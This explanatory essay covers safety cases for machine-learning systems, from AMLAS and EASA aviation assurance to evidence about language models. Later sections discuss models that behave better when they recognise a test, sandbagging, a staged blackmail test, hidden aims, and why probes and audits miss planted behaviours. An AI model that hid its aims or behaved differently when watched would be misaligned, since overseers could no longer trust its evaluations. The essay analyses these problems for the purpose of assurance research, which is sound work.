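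The direction of the bias therefore depends on the trial. If a tool misses properties that left obvious traces, it will probably miss natural ones too, but finding them is little evidence that it would find subtler aims. Failure on models designed to evade detection is weaker evidence against a tool, because an accidental aim might be less well hidden. In theory, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find, so a perfect record in trials could not rule out such behaviour.

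Tests on natural behaviour avoid these biases. Anthropic reports that its auditing agent also found unplanted behaviour in the Claude 4 models, including a "spiritual bliss" state that some conversations drifted into. That shows the agent isn't limited to planted properties. But nobody has a complete list of the behaviours it could have found, so we can't calculate a detection rate from such discoveries.

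## What is accepted as adequate evidence in safety approvals and model releases

Nobody knows how often current methods would miss a hidden aim that arose naturally, but regulators and developers still have to decide which systems people may use. Safety engineers support such decisions with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS is a University of York procedure for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component.

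### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims until each can rest on evidence. In one AMLAS example, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing:

1. When the car is 50 metres away, its detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.
2. The detector's neural network draws boxes around people in camera images. Each box must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
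3. Test results show whether the boxes stay within this limit.

An argument links the first requirement to the second, and it can be wrong even if the test results are perfect. A network that drew no boxes would meet the second requirement, so the safety case also needs a limit on missed pedestrians.

Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence. A critic can then point to the link they doubt. Suppose a claim depends on three links, and an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the test results are wrong, a 5% chance that the test conditions don't match real use, and a 10% chance that the written requirement misses something important. The assessor's confidence in the claim should be at least

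100% − 2% − 5% − 10% = 83%

however the doubts are related. Replacing the tests with a flawless proof would raise this only to 85%. Halving the doubt about the requirement would raise it to 88%. (These figures are illustrative.)

An engineer who can't remove a doubt can write it down as an assumption and watch for violations. Under AMLAS, for example, a car whose pedestrian detector was trained and tested only on daylight images has to monitor the light level and hand control to a human driver if it gets too dark. The designers can also make the claim depend less on the network, such as by adding a conventional sensor or having a clinician review each diagnosis.

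Such measures need their own justification. In another AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. The majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time if errors were independent. But consecutive frames look much alike, and taking the majority doesn't help if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five.

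### What AMLAS asks of tests and proofs

AMLAS accepts testing, formal verification or both, but the developer has to justify the choice. The test data must be separate from the training data and hidden from the developers, who might otherwise fix the particular cases in it instead of the general fault. The tests have to cover the ways conditions vary, including combinations, and the testers should concentrate on boundaries and known problem cases. If a network that predicts stopping distances fails at three isolated points, the testers may need to gather more data around each one to find the limits of the unsafe region. They also have to show that the test computer is representative enough of the one in the finished system.

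When a developer offers a proof as evidence, Hawkins and colleagues also require the developer to document why the formal properties sufficiently represent the original safety requirement, and to show that the mathematical model used in the proof is valid for both the network and its surroundings. The first requirement addresses the gap between what people want and the specification, and the second addresses the gap between the specification and the running system.

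Justifying the formal properties is the harder part for image networks. Hawkins and colleagues consider a proof that a classifier's answer for one image stays the same when each pixel value changes by less than 0.06. They object that a user learns little from this about how the network performs in rain. Rain changes many pixels by large amounts in a regular pattern, so most rainy versions of the image fall outside the set of images the proof covers. Most of that set is the original image with faint noise that no camera would produce. In AMLAS, a bound on the inputs is of little use as evidence until someone translates it into terms that matter for the application, such as steering angles.

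Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *Verification of the learned model* why this problem is worse for learned systems. Formal methods traditionally assume that engineers can determine what a program does from how they designed and built it. Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and data, but nobody designs its individual weights.

AMLAS requires developers to argue that the formal model represents the learned model and that the test environment represents the real one, but it leaves both claims undeveloped and gives little help in supporting them. A developer could follow the procedure and still write a weak justification, so the assurance depends on its reviewers.

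### From evidence about a network to a failure rate

A proof of local robustness concerns one input, while a regulator may want to know how often the system will fail. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, argue that such proofs can support low-level claims but can't justify the safety of a whole system by themselves. They propose using them as a starting point for a claim about the failure rate,

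failure rate = sum of O(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. A mistake on a common input therefore counts for more than one on a rare input.

Evidence from development, including proofs, gives the assessor some initial confidence that the failure rate is very low. Experience in use then raises or lowers that confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for assigning them. Zhao and colleagues instead ask for a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", and assume the worst about everything the statement leaves open.

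Suppose the system needs a failure rate of at most p. The assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than ε, which is lower than p, and the system then handles n cases without failing. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly ε, and a bad one has a rate only just above p, which makes it as hard as possible to tell them apart. Confidence that the system meets the requirement is then

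θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table shows the result for ε = 1 in 10,000 and p = 1 in 1,000.

| Initial confidence θ | After 3,000 cases without failure | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence from development matters most while a system has been used little. Without any initial confidence, this method never gives any assurance, because the assessor can always suppose the failure rate is just above the limit.

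The method has two weak points. Turning a set of robustness proofs into a value for θ requires judgement, since the proofs may cover only a tiny share of the inputs that occur in use. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent and that the system and its environment stay the same. Zhao and colleagues list justifying these assumptions as an open challenge. They note that when evidence is insufficient, an operator can still use a system under restrictions, accept the remaining risk, and relax them as confidence grows.

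### York's argument for interpretability

Interpretability can also be a claim that a safety case has to support. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". The developer has to show that:

- the method explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model;
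- the right people receive the explanation at the right time and in the right setting;
- they receive it in a form they can understand.

Ward and Habli apply this to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians see the map alongside the diagnosis. This suits them because they normally work in a similar order, identifying the tissues before making a diagnosis.

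According to Ward and Habli, the method is faithful by definition, because the explanation of the system's logic is the logic itself. This is true of the division into two steps, but the method doesn't explain how either network works internally. A clinician can compare the map with the scan but can't see why the second network chose its diagnosis. The division still gives some assurance that a saliency map wouldn't. If the second network receives only the tissue map, it can't rely directly on a hospital tag in the corner of the scan. The tag could influence the diagnosis only by changing the map, and a clinician might notice that change.

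AMLAS suggests testing such maps by showing them to users without the diagnosis. This tests whether people understand the maps, not whether they are faithful. Ward and Habli insist on both, and warn that even explanations that closely match a model's outputs can mislead. Such explanations may not capture what causes the output, several very different ones may match equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation.

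The pattern doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be, so a developer has to set that level for each use. An explanation that helps engineers find gaps in the training data may be too inaccurate for a clinician deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

In their April 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined what proofs could contribute to an approval in aviation. Their test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's summary, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

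Collins engineers describe the verification in more detail in a related paper. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties. Stability here is a form of local robustness. If x holds the sensor readings and f(x) is the estimated life, a property of this kind is

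|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in a set range around x

Kaulen and colleagues report that, in the version Collins supplied to the verification competition, between 2 and 16 inputs may change by 5% to 40%. For monotonicity, the inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%. A monotonicity property is meant to rule out absurd results, such as a longer estimated life when the readings show more wear.

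The engineers wanted these properties to hold everywhere, but checking that directly would have taken too much computation, so they checked them around the points in a test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for violations. They left for future work the question of how well the local results represent the global property.

A check around one test point could cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If the checked range covers 40% of the possible values for each of 16 inputs, the box around that point covers 0.4^16 of all combinations, or about one in 2 million. Many of the other combinations may never occur in a real bearing, but someone has to establish which ones can.

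The proofs also do not show that the estimates are accurate. Like the network that labels every image "stop sign", one that always estimated 500 hours would pass every check. The next table lists what an assessor would need to know about such a network. It is based on the ForMuLA summary and the outline of a draft industry standard in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by one of the Collins engineers.

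| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can small changes in the readings cause large changes in the estimate? | Proofs and searches for counterexamples |
| Can more wear lead to a longer estimate? | Proofs and searches for counterexamples |
| Do the data represent the conditions in which the network will work? | Data checks, partly statistical |
| Is the network accurate for bearings it hasn't seen? | Tests on separate data |
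| Does the installed program behave like the network that was analysed? | Tests on the intended hardware |

EASA's summary concludes that formal methods can help meet several key objectives in its guidance, including robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. It does not recommend a particular tool and calls for further development so that the tools can handle larger networks. The project demonstrated methods, so its success doesn't mean the bearing network is approved for use on aircraft.

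The consequences of an error also affect how much evidence is enough. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), airlines can get official credit for using ground-based health-monitoring programs in place of some scheduled maintenance, but only for tasks that don't affect safety. The operator's aviation authority must check that the program is effective and reliable. According to the paper, rules for assuring the analysis itself are still being written.

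### Simple networks and harmless failures

Cofer proposes that aviation begin with two kinds of network. The first is a network whose failure would have only minor effects. An assessor could treat it much like other software in that category, testing whether it meets its requirements and considering some added information about its data, architecture and operating conditions.

The second is a simple network with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs. Cofer thinks such a network could perform even the most critical functions if its developers controlled the data rigorously and showed that the network generalises well, is robust and has no unintended behaviour. They could rule out unintended behaviour with formal methods, conventional mathematics, or extremely dense training and test data. He says complex networks, such as those that process camera images, can't yet meet these objectives.

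Unintended behaviour needs separate attention because two standard checks on aircraft software don't work for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program, but Cofer points out that tests can easily do this for a network without revealing a fault. Engineers also trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace a single weight to one.

Proofs can help fill this gap. Cofer describes work with two colleagues on a network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions. Using their verifier, they confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction when the two are less than 2,750 metres apart. They also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft doesn't turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

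Another Collins demonstration handled such faults while the system was running. A monitor predicted the paths that the network's plan and a simpler backup plan would produce, and chose between the plans. The engineers tested this on a deliberately defective network. As with the backup controllers in Guaranteed Safe AI, the safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, so the developer has less to prove about the network.

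### EASA's rules in 2026

EASA does not yet have final rules for approving AI in aircraft. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, which sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

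The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA distinguishes these from systems with less supervision:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without any link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps people to gather information or make decisions |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes actions itself, with human oversight |
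| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

For now, developers can use EASA's concept paper, which is guidance, not law. EASA published the second issue in March 2024 and a draft of the third, for comment, in June 2026. The draft adds Level 3 systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

This guidance includes formal methods alongside other evidence. In May 2022, EASA launched Machine Learning Application Approval, a two-year research project to find concrete ways to meet the objectives, and the bearing study later served as an input to it. The project tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection for maintenance. EASA lists data representativeness and generalisation guarantees among the project's main topics in its announcement of the final report. A proof about the weights cannot show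 that the data represent real flights or that the requirement was right.

### Evidence from inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

The developer of a general-purpose language model has a harder task than an aircraft manufacturer because the range of possible inputs has no clear boundary, users keep finding new applications, and a verifier cannot check a requirement such as "the model is aligned". At release, developers usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results.

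Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, shows how evidence from a model's activations can bear on one step of an argument. Anthropic concluded from behavioural tests that the model was better aligned than its predecessors. But the model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved less well in ordinary use.

The researchers looked for internal representations associated with recognising artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them, and repeated some of the tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some cases. Anthropic treated this as a concern but kept its overall conclusion, because the model still compared well with earlier models.

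In a safety case, the experiment would address the assumption that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. It is more informative than another set of ordinary tests, because the model might recognise all of those as tests. But suppressing the representations may have left some recognition in place or disturbed something else, so the result doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use.

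Researchers got a similar result in the staged blackmail test of the same model when they removed directions for "fake" and related concepts. Both experiments make good test results weaker evidence that the model will behave well in use, and neither can establish that it has no hidden aim.

An argument for release that relied on a clean internal inspection would also need evidence that the inspection would have found a problem if there were one. In the sandbagging trial, investigators had a probe that correctly singled out one of the two sandbagging models, but they mostly ignored it because they couldn't establish what it measured. AMLAS requires a documented justification for translating a safety requirement into a formal property. A developer could reasonably demand a similar justification for a probe, covering why its score represents deception and how often the probe fails on models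 like the one being released.

### A reliable check, or one layer among several

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argues that interpretability could eventually provide a much stronger check, similar to a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. He expects such tests to become an important part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models, and he sets a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

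Amodei's case for interpretability rests partly on its independence from training. Training can teach a model to appear aligned, so tests of its behaviour may share the weaknesses of the training. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers keep out of training to measure performance without bias. The comparison also implies that developers shouldn't keep training a model until its interpretability scan looks right, since a test set stops being useful once a model trains on it.

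Neel Nanda, who leads a team of interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are on course to provide highly reliable assurance about systems more capable than people. Current tools make errors in describing activations and leave a long tail of the model's computation unexplained, so an investigator who finds no deception can't easily tell whether there was none or the tools missed it.

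Nanda still thinks the research is worthwhile as one layer of protection among several. Probes could monitor a model with little computation, and activations could help explain strange behaviour. Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested could also make other tests more informative.

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose that three checks each miss 30% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, all three miss only

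0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But if, for example, 20% of dangerous models can evade every check, the combined miss rate is at least 20%, however many similar checks a developer adds. Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem for systems with a backup, since a case that is hard for the main system is often hard for the backup too.

The best argument for including interpretability in Nanda's scheme is that a model that recognises a test may defeat every check on its behaviour at once, while a method that reads its activations might still work. The evidence for this is mixed. The probe in the sandbagging trial worked, but in the larger trials with planted behaviours, access to internals helped little or not at all with the models that were hardest to audit.

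The trials so far support Nanda's view of present methods. The best tool in *AuditBench* missed 42% of planted behaviours, far more than Amodei's scan could be allowed to miss. The trials provide weaker evidence about what future methods could achieve, and Amodei's essay describes the scan as a future goal.

Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have since changed their research accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, the team explains that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now prefers problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on tasks with results that others can check. A method developed this way could supply the missing step in an argument for release if the task resembled the developer's decision. For example, the task could measure how often the method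 exposes models that behave well only when they recognise a test.
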